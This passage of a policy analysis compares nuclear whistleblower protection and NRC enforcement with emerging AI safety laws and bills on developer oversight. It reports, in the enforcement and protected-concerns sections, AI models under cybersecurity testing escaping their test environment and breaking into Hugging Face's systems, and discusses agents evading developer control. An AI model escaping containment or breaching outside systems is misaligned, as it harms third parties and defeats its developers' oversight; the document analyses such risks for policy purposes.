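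The parties settled 22 of the 164 cases at the investigation stage, 49 of the 118 before judges, and 74 of the 217 that reached the Secretary. The department could not match its records from one stage to the next, so these figures can't be combined into an overall success rate. But a count of favorable rulings alone would leave out many workers who got something by settling.

Settlements may not have done much for the colleagues of workers who spoke up. Garde told the Better Government Association that in the confidential mediation the NRC has offered since 2004, workers often accept back pay and agree to quit or to stop talking about the safety concerns they had raised. The NRC must still look into those concerns, but she thought companies took them less seriously once the worker had stopped pushing. The NRC believes that early mediation repairs damage to a workplace faster than an investigation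 would. Either could be true in a particular case, but if a settlement is secret, coworkers see only that someone complained and then left.

### Are the plants safer?

Some of what workers tell the NRC is useful. Over the five years to 2024, the agency substantiated an average of about 22 percent of the concerns it received about reactors and 47 percent of those about other users of nuclear materials. A substantiated concern may still be minor, and nobody has measured how many accidents these reports prevented.

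Reactors have also become safer by several measures. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that "precursors", events or equipment failures that could have led to an accident, fell by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2024. Since 2020, plants have had about half as many sudden reactor shutdowns a year as in the early 2000s. The NRC staff credit modified plants, better maintenance and additional safety equipment, and do not mention greater willingness to speak up. That willingness may also have contributed, since somebody has to report a faulty valve before a maintenance crew can fix it.

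We can't tell from these trends whether the rules made a difference, because every US reactor is subject to the same ban on retaliation and the same NRC expectation, which leaves no comparison group. We also can't compare the years before and after the 1996 policy statement, because these figures start four years after it. Comparing plants where workers are afraid to speak up with plants where they aren't could be misleading, since bad managers may cause both the fear and the equipment failures.

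Davis-Besse is the strongest evidence that the policy was not enough. The plant's owner found the acid damage to the reactor lid in 2002, six years after the NRC issued the policy. The reactor stayed shut for two years while the company replaced the lid and fixed many other safety problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) reports that, by the NRC's estimate, the plant had come closer to a meltdown than any other US reactor since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. At a public meeting near the plant in April 2002, the NRC presented its assessment of the previous year, which rated Davis-Besse among the top performers in the country.

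If Garde was right that workers there had stopped raising issues because nothing happened when they did, better protection against dismissal would have helped only a little. Lochbaum pointed out that NRC inspectors could already read the company's problem reports, which also suggests that such protection would have made little difference.

One bad failure doesn't prove that the policy was useless. When a worker's report leads to a repair in time, there is no near-disaster to investigate, so successes are much harder to find than failures like Davis-Besse. But the case shows that a regulator can't just state what it expects, ban retaliation, and assume that a quiet plant with good ratings is safe.

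### A regulator with fewer inspection hours

The NRC is now cutting back its baseline inspections, which every plant receives regardless of its record. On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved changes that, together with others made in 2025 and changes to security inspections, reduce baseline inspection hours by an estimated 38 percent. The staff's plan, which the commissioners amended, would have reduced them from 2,018 to 1,245 a year at a typical two-reactor site.

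In the NRC (2026) announcement, chairman Ho Nieh said that the changes "right-size our oversight program" and reflect the industry's high levels of safety performance. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* adds that some inspections used a lot of resources and produced very few findings. Congress had also told the agency in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to make its oversight more efficient, and President Trump had directed it in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens. At least two resident inspectors will remain at each operating plant.

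The staff acknowledged that fewer inspections could delay the discovery of early signs that a plant's safety is declining. Citing survey data and the industry's performance, they also recommended spending fewer hours reviewing boric acid corrosion, which nearly destroyed Davis-Besse's reactor lid.

The March decision did not change the ban on retaliation or the allegation program, but it does affect how the NRC checks workplaces. Every two years, a team of four inspectors had visited each plant to examine how it found and corrected problems. These teams also asked workers whether they felt free to raise concerns, as one did at St. Lucie. The staff wanted to end the routine team visits and have resident inspectors monitor the work environment, with a special inspection if they or the allegation program found cause for concern. The commissioners kept the team but told the staff to send it every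 three years, cut it to two inspectors, and narrow its scope to companies' corrective action programs, the systems for tracking and fixing problems. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the new inspection procedure, took effect on September 1 and budgets 64 to 81 hours for each visit.

The commissioners did not mention the safety-conscious work environment in their decision, but a smaller team with a narrower task will probably learn less about it. At St. Lucie, the routine team interviewed 12 people from other departments and found that they felt free to speak. The NRC confirmed that operators were afraid to speak up only because it did a separate evaluation with about 75 interviews.

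The NRC's independence is also in dispute. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Trump fired one commissioner in June 2025, that another resigned that summer, and that the agency lost more than 10 percent of its staff in a year. Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the Department of Energy or the White House. A separate executive order requires the White House to review the NRC's significant rules before publication. *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025) says this review is meant to increase accountability and consistency, and lists "ensuring regulatory integrity" during the reforms among the agency's main challenges. Neither source describes interference in a retaliation case. Still, workers who take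 a concern past their company to the regulator need to believe it will act even when its findings are unwelcome, and a public dispute over who controls the NRC is unlikely to strengthen that belief.

On September 18, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur sent the NRC a letter with 17 requests for information about the reforms, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published. They asked for NRC employees' formal dissents, a list of oversight work the agency had postponed or narrowed, and the conditions for restoring a requirement it had removed. They did not ask whether plant workers still felt free to raise concerns.

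The NRC's staff intend to assess the new inspection program by December 2028, and the commissioners have said they could adjust it if safety performance declines significantly. Such a decline may be a late sign of trouble in the workplace, since Davis-Besse still had excellent ratings when its owner found the hole in the reactor lid.

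## Choosing what can enforce the duty when AI developers hold no license

The NRC controls a reactor's license, so it can delay something the company badly wants, and it can act when it loses confidence in the company without first proving retaliation. AI developers have no such license, so anyone who wants to hold them to a similar standard has to find these powers elsewhere, do without them, or create a license.

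Lawmakers and officials have tried or proposed at least seven ways to make AI developers meet safety duties, and most of the recent bills combine several.

| Method | Who enforces it | What the company could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Statute with civil penalties | Usually an attorney general | A fine |
| Private right to sue | The employee | Back pay, legal fees, a court order |
| General law | A state attorney general | Penalties, a court order |
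| Conditions on government contracts | The agency that buys | The contract |
| Licensed private auditors | The auditor, who can refer problems to government | A clean audit, then fines |
| Voluntary commitments | The company, under political pressure | Reputation and goodwill |
| License | A regulator | Permission to release a model or to operate |

### Fines under state law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, relies mainly on fines. A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, fails to report a serious incident, or doesn't follow its own frontier AI framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue to collect these fines.

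SB 53's fines don't cover retaliation. They apply only to the duties the law added to the Business and Professions Code, and the whistleblower protections are in the Labor Code. If a developer fires a tester for warning the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, the tester can sue, but the state can't collect the $1 million fine. The same is true if a large developer never sets up the anonymous reporting process that SB 53 requires, or ignores the reports it receives. Other California labor laws might still impose penalties, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

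The fines could apply indirectly, because the framework has to describe the company's internal governance practices and the company can be fined for not following it. If a developer promised in its framework to answer every safety concern within 30 days, the attorney general could presumably enforce that promise. But the company decides how much detail to include, and can later remove the promise if it publishes a justification. A cautious company lawyer would probably advise against making such a promise.

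To meet opponents' objections, legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that critics complained the late changes left too few people eligible for protection.

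New York similarly cut the maximum penalties in its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in final form in March 2026 and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million, down from $30 million. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and shares enforcement with the attorney general (Davis Polk, *New York Joins California*). This office is the closest thing any state has to a standing regulator of frontier developers. However, the act has no whistleblower protections (DLA Piper, 2026) and gives private individuals no right to sue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts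 the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, includes California's whistleblower protections and New York's higher fines for repeat violations, according to DLA Piper. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is also the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The whistleblower duties begin in January 2027 and the audits a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

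Fines have advantages. A legislature can adopt them without building a new agency, companies know in advance what they must do, and a court decides whether they did it. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. Besides punishing violations, SB 53 is a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report.

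Using fines to enforce a workplace standard, though, has drawbacks already seen at the NRC. Someone has to prove a violation, and a team's fear of raising concerns is not itself a violation. The fines are also small.

### How small

A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, ten times the level at which SB 53 counts a company as large, takes in about $570,000 an hour. The maximum fine for one violation is less than two hours of that revenue.

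Now suppose that a regulator could delay the company's next model by 30 days. The company would keep selling its existing products and would lose only the revenue the new model would have added. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, the delay would cost about $41 million. The 10 percent is a guess, but any increase above a quarter of 1 percent would make the delay cost more than SB 53's maximum fine.

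The comparison below assumes that each violation lasts 30 days. The NRC can count each day of a violation as a separate violation, but SB 53 sets its fine per violation and does not count days separately. The FRONTIER Act is a federal bill from July 2026.

| Measure | Cost to the company over 30 days |
|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million |
| NRC, $372,240 a day | $11 million |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation, $1 million a day | $30 million |
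| Release delayed by 30 days | $41 million |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order, $10 million a day | $300 million |

All of these figures except the delay estimate are maximums, which regulators rarely impose. The delay estimate counts revenue, not profit, and some of that revenue would be postponed rather than lost. But it leaves out customers who switch to a rival in the meantime, which may worry executives most.

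AI developers do seem to worry about delay. In mid-2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working to make the models generally available as fast as it could. The Center for American Progress treats the episode as the start of a practice of government approval, because Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

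A legislature could make fines large enough to matter by setting them as a share of revenue. A fine of one percent would cost the company in this example $50 million. The state would still have to prove that the company broke a rule.

### Suits by employees and by states

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, relies mainly on an employee's right to sue. An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department did not act. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, according to *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker. It lists no progress on the bill since its introduction. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali,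 Ganz and Koch (2026) wrote in August, in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, that the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote.

This method needs no license or technical agency. It works even if the government has no interest in the case, which is a serious advantage when officials are friendly with the companies they oversee. Under SB 53, a judge deciding whether to grant an employee a temporary injunction must consider the chilling effect on other employees, an idea borrowed from nuclear regulation.

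But an employee can sue only after being punished, so a researcher whose warning sits unanswered for a year has no loss that a court can restore. The awards are also small for a large developer. For a researcher who earned $500,000 a year and was out of work for two years, double back pay comes to $2 million, or about three and a half hours of revenue for the company in the example. Private suits are worth having because they help the person who spoke up, but they are a weak way to make a company run a good workplace. They would be less effective still if they ended in secret settlements, as nuclear cases commonly do.

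A state can also sue under laws that were not written for AI. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, lets the attorney general sue over unlawful business practices, seeking a court order and up to $2,500 per violation. An attorney general can use such a law immediately and can demand documents and testimony.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over an incident in July. OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had got out of their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

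Claims of this kind could affect how companies treat internal warnings, because an employee's warning about a weak safeguard before an accident is evidence that the accident was foreseeable. A sensible company would therefore take warnings seriously and fix what it can, but a less sensible one would discourage staff from putting them in writing. Liability alone may produce either response, so it works better alongside a duty to record and answer concerns.

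The other weakness of a suit like California's is that it starts after something has gone wrong and may take years. Proposals made in California the same month for shutdown powers and independent monitors would bring the state's powers closer to the NRC's. A monitor with access to employees could do what Little Harbor, the outside overseer, did at Millstone.

### Contracts and promises

A government agency that buys AI can put conditions in the contract. For instance, it could require a survey of the developer's safety staff or a board to review proposed dismissals, and refuse to renew the contract if the developer failed to comply. Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code already forbids federal contractors from punishing employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing connected with a contract, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

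Agencies can write specific contract terms quickly, but a new administration can drop them just as quickly. The terms don't bind a developer that sells nothing to the government, and they have little force against one that earns nearly all its revenue elsewhere. An agency that depends on a model may also be reluctant to stop using it over a problem in the developer's research department. Federal contracts could also weaken state protections, since SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and the federal government.

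Voluntary commitments are quicker still. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general) with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Under the accord, six companies, listed by Reuters as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House task force set December 31 as the deadline for hiring the auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

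Those standards could easily include a few duties from the nuclear model, such as answering each concern and telling the employee the result, and no legislature would have to act. But if a company ignored these duties, the White House could do little under the accord except complain or become less helpful.

In an earlier pledge, made at the White House in July 2023, leading AI companies promised to encourage outsiders to find and report problems in their systems. Nearly a year later few of them had done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). Two weeks before the accord, the advocacy group ARI organized a letter to senators in which it and other groups argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. They listed whistleblower protection only among several other measures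 that deserve attention, so even the companies' critics did not treat it as part of the minimum.

### Licensing the auditor

Several federal bills would have the government license independent verification organizations rather than AI developers. These private bodies would check whether a developer manages its risks adequately, and the developer would have to hire one.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Under the draft, a small center in the Commerce Department would license auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The center could revoke a license if an auditor lost its independence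 or used outdated methods. Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day. IAPP's *A view from DC* stressed that the draft would not license AI itself, because no federal agency could veto a model's release.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts that the two representatives and four cosponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* describes a stronger role for the auditor, which would assess the largest developers continuously and have access to unredacted records at any time. The auditor would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then suspend work on the model.

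An auditor with that access could learn a lot about a workplace, and the July bill has it assess the developer's governance as well as its technical safeguards. The bill also has a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days. If that official required each framework to include a process for raising and answering concerns, the auditor would have to check the process, and a company that ignored it could face the daily fine. That requirement would close the gap in SB 53 that lets a developer leave such promises out.

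Supporters also like the flexibility. Andrew Freedman, who heads the organization Fathom, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that competing verifiers who are accountable for results can keep up with the technology, while fixed rules can't.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that reports that employees are afraid to raise concerns may not get next year's contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) raises this concern about today's safety assessments, which come from the developers or from vendors they select. The July bill would have the GAO report every year on whether the auditors remained independent, a sensible but slow check. The June draft would also have protected auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, removing one reason to be strict.

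Little Harbor's judgment carried weight at Millstone because the NRC had to accept the firm first and could keep the reactors shut afterward. Private auditors can probably judge a workplace at least as well as a government inspector, but their findings matter only if someone with power over the company acts on them.

Neither version of this plan did much for whistleblowers. The June draft protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law. The July bill dropped that protection and would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The ban on retaliation in California's SB 53 might have survived, because retaliation isn't one of those subjects. But the ban protects, among other things, reports that a developer broke SB 53's transparency rules, which the July bill targeted. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do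 Something*, had already judged the June draft the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance, because of how much state law it would override.

### Bills that would let the government stop a release

The newest bills would leave stronger state laws in place and give the government power to block a dangerous model, which is much closer to the NRC's authority.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, from November, is the mildest of these three bills. Hashim and colleagues note that it sets no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set safety standards and test models itself through evaluators placed inside the companies, and the Secretary of Commerce could block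 a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would include civil penalties and emergency authority. Targeted News Service dates the full draft to December 2.

Hashim and colleagues don't say whether any of the three protects whistleblowers. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

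| Law or bill | Status | Enforcer | Heaviest sanction | Whistleblower provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Attorney general; employees for retaliation | $1 million per violation | Yes, but outside the fines |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | Financial Services office, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| SB 315, Illinois | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes |
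| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced May 2025; defense-bill amendment proposed June 2026 | Labor Department, then federal courts | Reinstatement, double back pay | The whole bill |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Federal and state attorneys general | $1 million a day | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Introduced, since revised | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | Suspended model; for defying the order, $10 million a day and criminal liability if willful | None |
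| FRONTIER Act, November | Proposed | New Commerce regulator | Blocked model | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | New Commerce regulator | No approval, no release | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Commerce Department | Blocked release | Unclear |

A regulator with the power to block a model may not have the power to act on problems in the developer's workplace. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue an emergency order only after finding that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and the company could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. These limits are reasonable for such a drastic power, but they mean the secretary could not issue an order on the ground that most of a safety team was afraid to speak. The NRC believes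 it could act on that ground in a serious enough case.

The MONITOR Act would license models, whereas the NRC licenses a company to run a plant. A model could pass every test even if the developer's researchers had stopped reporting what the tests missed. To support a workplace standard, the government would have to assess the developer as well as the model, either by licensing the company or by approving a model only if its developer's workplace meets the standard.

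### The case against a license

Licensing frontier AI is an old proposal by the field's standards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once argued for it, before US policy turned against regulation and lawmakers settled on asking companies to publish safety frameworks. Critics make three main objections to licensing, and each has some merit.

One drawback of licensing is cost. A developer would have to prepare applications, run extra tests and wait for approval, which would also delay any benefits to the public. The direct expense is easy to exaggerate. The July FRONTIER Act reserved its toughest duties for companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. If a license cost such a company $50 million a year, it would add about 1.5 percent to that spending. The estimate of $41 million for a single month of waiting suggests that delay would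 cost more. Licensing the company would involve less waiting than approving each model, because the developer could keep releasing models unless the regulator stepped in, much as a reactor's operator can run it from day to day without asking the NRC.

Critics also argue that licensing protects the largest firms, which can afford the lawyers and may help to write the criteria. OpenAI's early enthusiasm for licensing has not eased this suspicion. Thresholds based on spending and computing power would exempt small companies, but not a newcomer about to catch up with the leaders, which is the competitor they would most like to slow down. A regulator could reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by publishing its criteria and charging fees in proportion to revenue.

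Still, large firms try to shape the rules whether or not there is a license. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. If Hashim is right, at least one leading developer sees more advantage in a weak regulator than in a strict one that keeps out rivals.

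The complaint about slow agencies is harder to answer. Licensing depends on the people who administer it, and there are few of them. An understaffed agency is likely to either delay applications or approve them without enough scrutiny. The Commerce Department's testing center, which the administration now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In a critique of one proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a requirement to test models before release would be only as effective as the center's capacity allowed.

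The institute also replied in part that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a private auditing industry built from nothing. The June draft would have given the center $100 million a year for three years. But hiring takes time, and Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency powers would begin almost at once.

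Another risk, recently illustrated by nuclear regulation, is that officials who can stop a release can also use that power to do favors or settle scores. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the testing center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a lawsuit over how little federal agencies have revealed about their testing of frontier models.

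This argument supports being careful about who holds the power, but it's less convincing as a case against licensing, because the government has already delayed a release with no licensing requirement in place. Officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and no statute set criteria for the request or gave the company a hearing. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach. A developer that fears arbitrary treatment might be better off with published rules and a court to appeal to.

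A legislature probably does not need to require approval of every model to enforce a safety-conscious work environment. It could require each large developer to have a process for raising and answering concerns, let government-assigned auditors check how the process works, and fine the company for each day it neglects the process. The regulator could delay the next release only if it found that employees were widely afraid to speak up and that the company had failed to fix this. The NRC did roughly this at Millstone, except that the AI developer would know the conditions beforehand. Such a delay would be rare and the company would certainly contest it, so the regulator would need evidence of fear that could stand up in court. In 2003, the NRC doubted that it could reliably produce such evidence.

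## Defining which AI concerns are protected

Employees need to know whether a ban on retaliation covers a concern before they raise it. Nuclear workers can usually find this out, but AI researchers often can't, which gives some force to the objection that AI hazards are too vague for a nuclear-style regime.

### What a nuclear worker can check

A reactor's license includes technical specifications, which limit how the plant may run and list the safety equipment that must be working. At a typical pressurized-water reactor, the specifications allow no leakage through the walls of the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and at most one gallon a minute of leakage that operators can't trace. Other documents record the pressures, temperatures and loads that the designers expected each part to bear. An engineer who finds a damp patch or an overloaded pipe support can therefore look up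 the limit, much as George Galatis could check Millstone's refueling practice against its license.

The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.7, covers reports of possible violations, so an employer may not punish a worker for reporting a violation that turned out not to exist. This matters because the NRC substantiates only a minority of the concerns it receives about reactors. If the rule protected only workers whose concerns were substantiated, few people would risk reporting one.

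But the rule depends on there being requirements to violate. It gives broad protection because the NRC has so many requirements that most real hazards at a plant violate at least one. The same wording in an AI law would protect much less, because few AI safety requirements exist. To that extent, the problem is a shortage of rules and has little to do with the technology. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer on its own, escapes its test environment in 3 of 200 runs. The researcher has a precise result, but no document sets an acceptable number of escapes.

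### An engineer's warning

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test is a useful example for comparing the possible standards. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told the government.

The answer depends on details, so suppose the employee was an engineer in California who maintained the test environments and noticed in May 2026 that agents under test might be able to reach computers outside the company. The engineer told a manager, who did nothing. The engineer then wrote to the state's attorney general, and the company fired them for it.

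### Violations of law

California's general whistleblower statute, *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*, protects employees in every industry who give information to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. Another person with the same facts would also have to find the belief reasonable, so an honest suspicion is not enough, but the employee doesn't need proof. The statute applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which is important for safety researchers.

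CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice for employees of a California state university, adds unsafe working conditions to the list. These are dangers to employees' own health or safety, so they would not include an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, which puts no colleague at risk.

In May, no specific rule required a developer to keep its test agents away from outside systems. A break-in might violate computer crime laws, but nobody had broken into anything yet, and those laws generally punish people who act intentionally. Section 1102.5 would therefore probably not have protected the engineer.

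A new requirement could change that. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to the federal bill after the Hugging Face incident. If Congress required developers to contain agents under test, the same warning would become a report of a possible violation.

### The developer's own framework

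SB 53 makes some of a company's promises legally binding. A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. No frontier developer, large or small, may make such statements about catastrophic risk. Neither ban covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

Because a breach of the framework is now a violation of state law, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports one with reasonable cause. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this as that law's major success. For the first time, employees can correct a company's public statements about its framework, although only by telling the authorities. They can also report that the company missed the deadline for disclosing a critical safety incident, which is normally 15 days.

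The framework might serve the same purpose as a reactor's license terms, since it at least gives employees a text to compare with what the company is doing. SB 53 requires it to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The engineer could have cited a promise to test agents only on machines with no route to the internet, but a promise of "appropriate safeguards" would have been too vague to help much.

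The main weakness is that the company writes the standard. A nuclear company also drafts its own technical specifications as part of its license application, but the NRC has to approve them and, generally, any changes to them. No official has to approve an AI developer's framework, and the developer can change it alone if it publishes a justification within 30 days. The developer also has reason to keep its promises vague, since employees can report it for breaking specific ones. It can redact trade secrets and security details from the published version, so an employee on another team may not know exactly what the company promised.

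The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bring the framework closer to a license. The Commerce Department could set thresholds and methods for assessing catastrophic risk, and licensed auditors would judge whether each framework was adequate based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor might be able to apply that test, but an engineer can't look up the answer the way a nuclear worker looks up a leak rate. Thresholds from the department would help the engineer more, but the draft permits them without requiring them. Both the framework requirement and the power to write rules would expire after three years.

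The draft would also give employees a much clearer violation to report if a developer hid an incident like the July break-in. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the draft counts any loss of control and any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures.

### Catastrophic risk

SB 53 also protects some reports where nobody has broken a law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

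- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that this produces some odd results. A risk of 49 deaths is too small to count. A model that might kill hundreds of people at different times and in different ways might not count either, because no single incident would be large enough. The law also doesn't cover a cyberattack of any size if a person directs the model to carry it out.

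The text of SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk, which they can do before any harm occurs. The San Francisco Public Press, however, listed employees as "not protected" before harm occurs when it compared SB 53 with other safety laws. The newspaper relied on the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly does require that harm has happened. That definition determines what companies must report and which employees the law covers, not what those employees may report. When the newspaper asked Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, whether it protected people who spoke before the harm, he replied, "I think it would be before or after."

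A more serious problem is that this protection extends only to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI finds it unclear who this includes. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to a loss of property. A broad reading would therefore cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would cover only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. A court may eventually decide, but until then employees have to guess whether they are covered before they raise a concern.

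The law is also inconsistent about what the employee must believe. Covered employees may use a large developer's anonymous internal process if they believe in good faith that a danger exists. Good faith requires only honesty, so a poorly reasoned belief qualifies. The ban on retaliation, however, protects only employees who have reasonable cause for their belief. LawAI notes that an employee could therefore use the process as the law intends and still have no claim under this section if the company identified and fired them. The legislature could fix this by requiring only good faith in both places, at least for internal reports.

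The engineer's warning fits the law's categories well, since they include autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade control. The scale of the possible harm is harder to establish. The engineer could argue that an agent able to break into one company might also be able to break into a hospital network or an electric utility, and that the damage might exceed $1 billion. The company would reply that several more things would have to go wrong before a gap in a test environment caused that much damage. The engineer would also have to show that maintaining test environments counts as addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They would have a reasonable case on both points, but they could not have been sure in May that it would succeed.

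### Substantial and specific danger

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for a report to be protected. It would protect reports of AI-related violations of federal law, and of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The employee would have to reasonably believe that the conduct fit one of these descriptions. The bill would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system.

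The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have required more than speculation but not a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. It said that a danger should not qualify if it could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions. That approach probably favors a researcher with a worrying test result over one worried about what models will be able to do in ten years.

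In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to delete the new phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that it would make employees establish both a danger and an inadequate response to it, when nobody knows what response is adequate. An employer could defend itself by pointing to almost anything it had done, however cosmetic.

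Read literally, the bill may also protect an employee's first warning to a manager less than a second one, even though the NRC prefers that employees tell a manager first. When an employee has just discovered a danger, the company has had no chance to respond, so it is hard to see what failure the employee is reporting.

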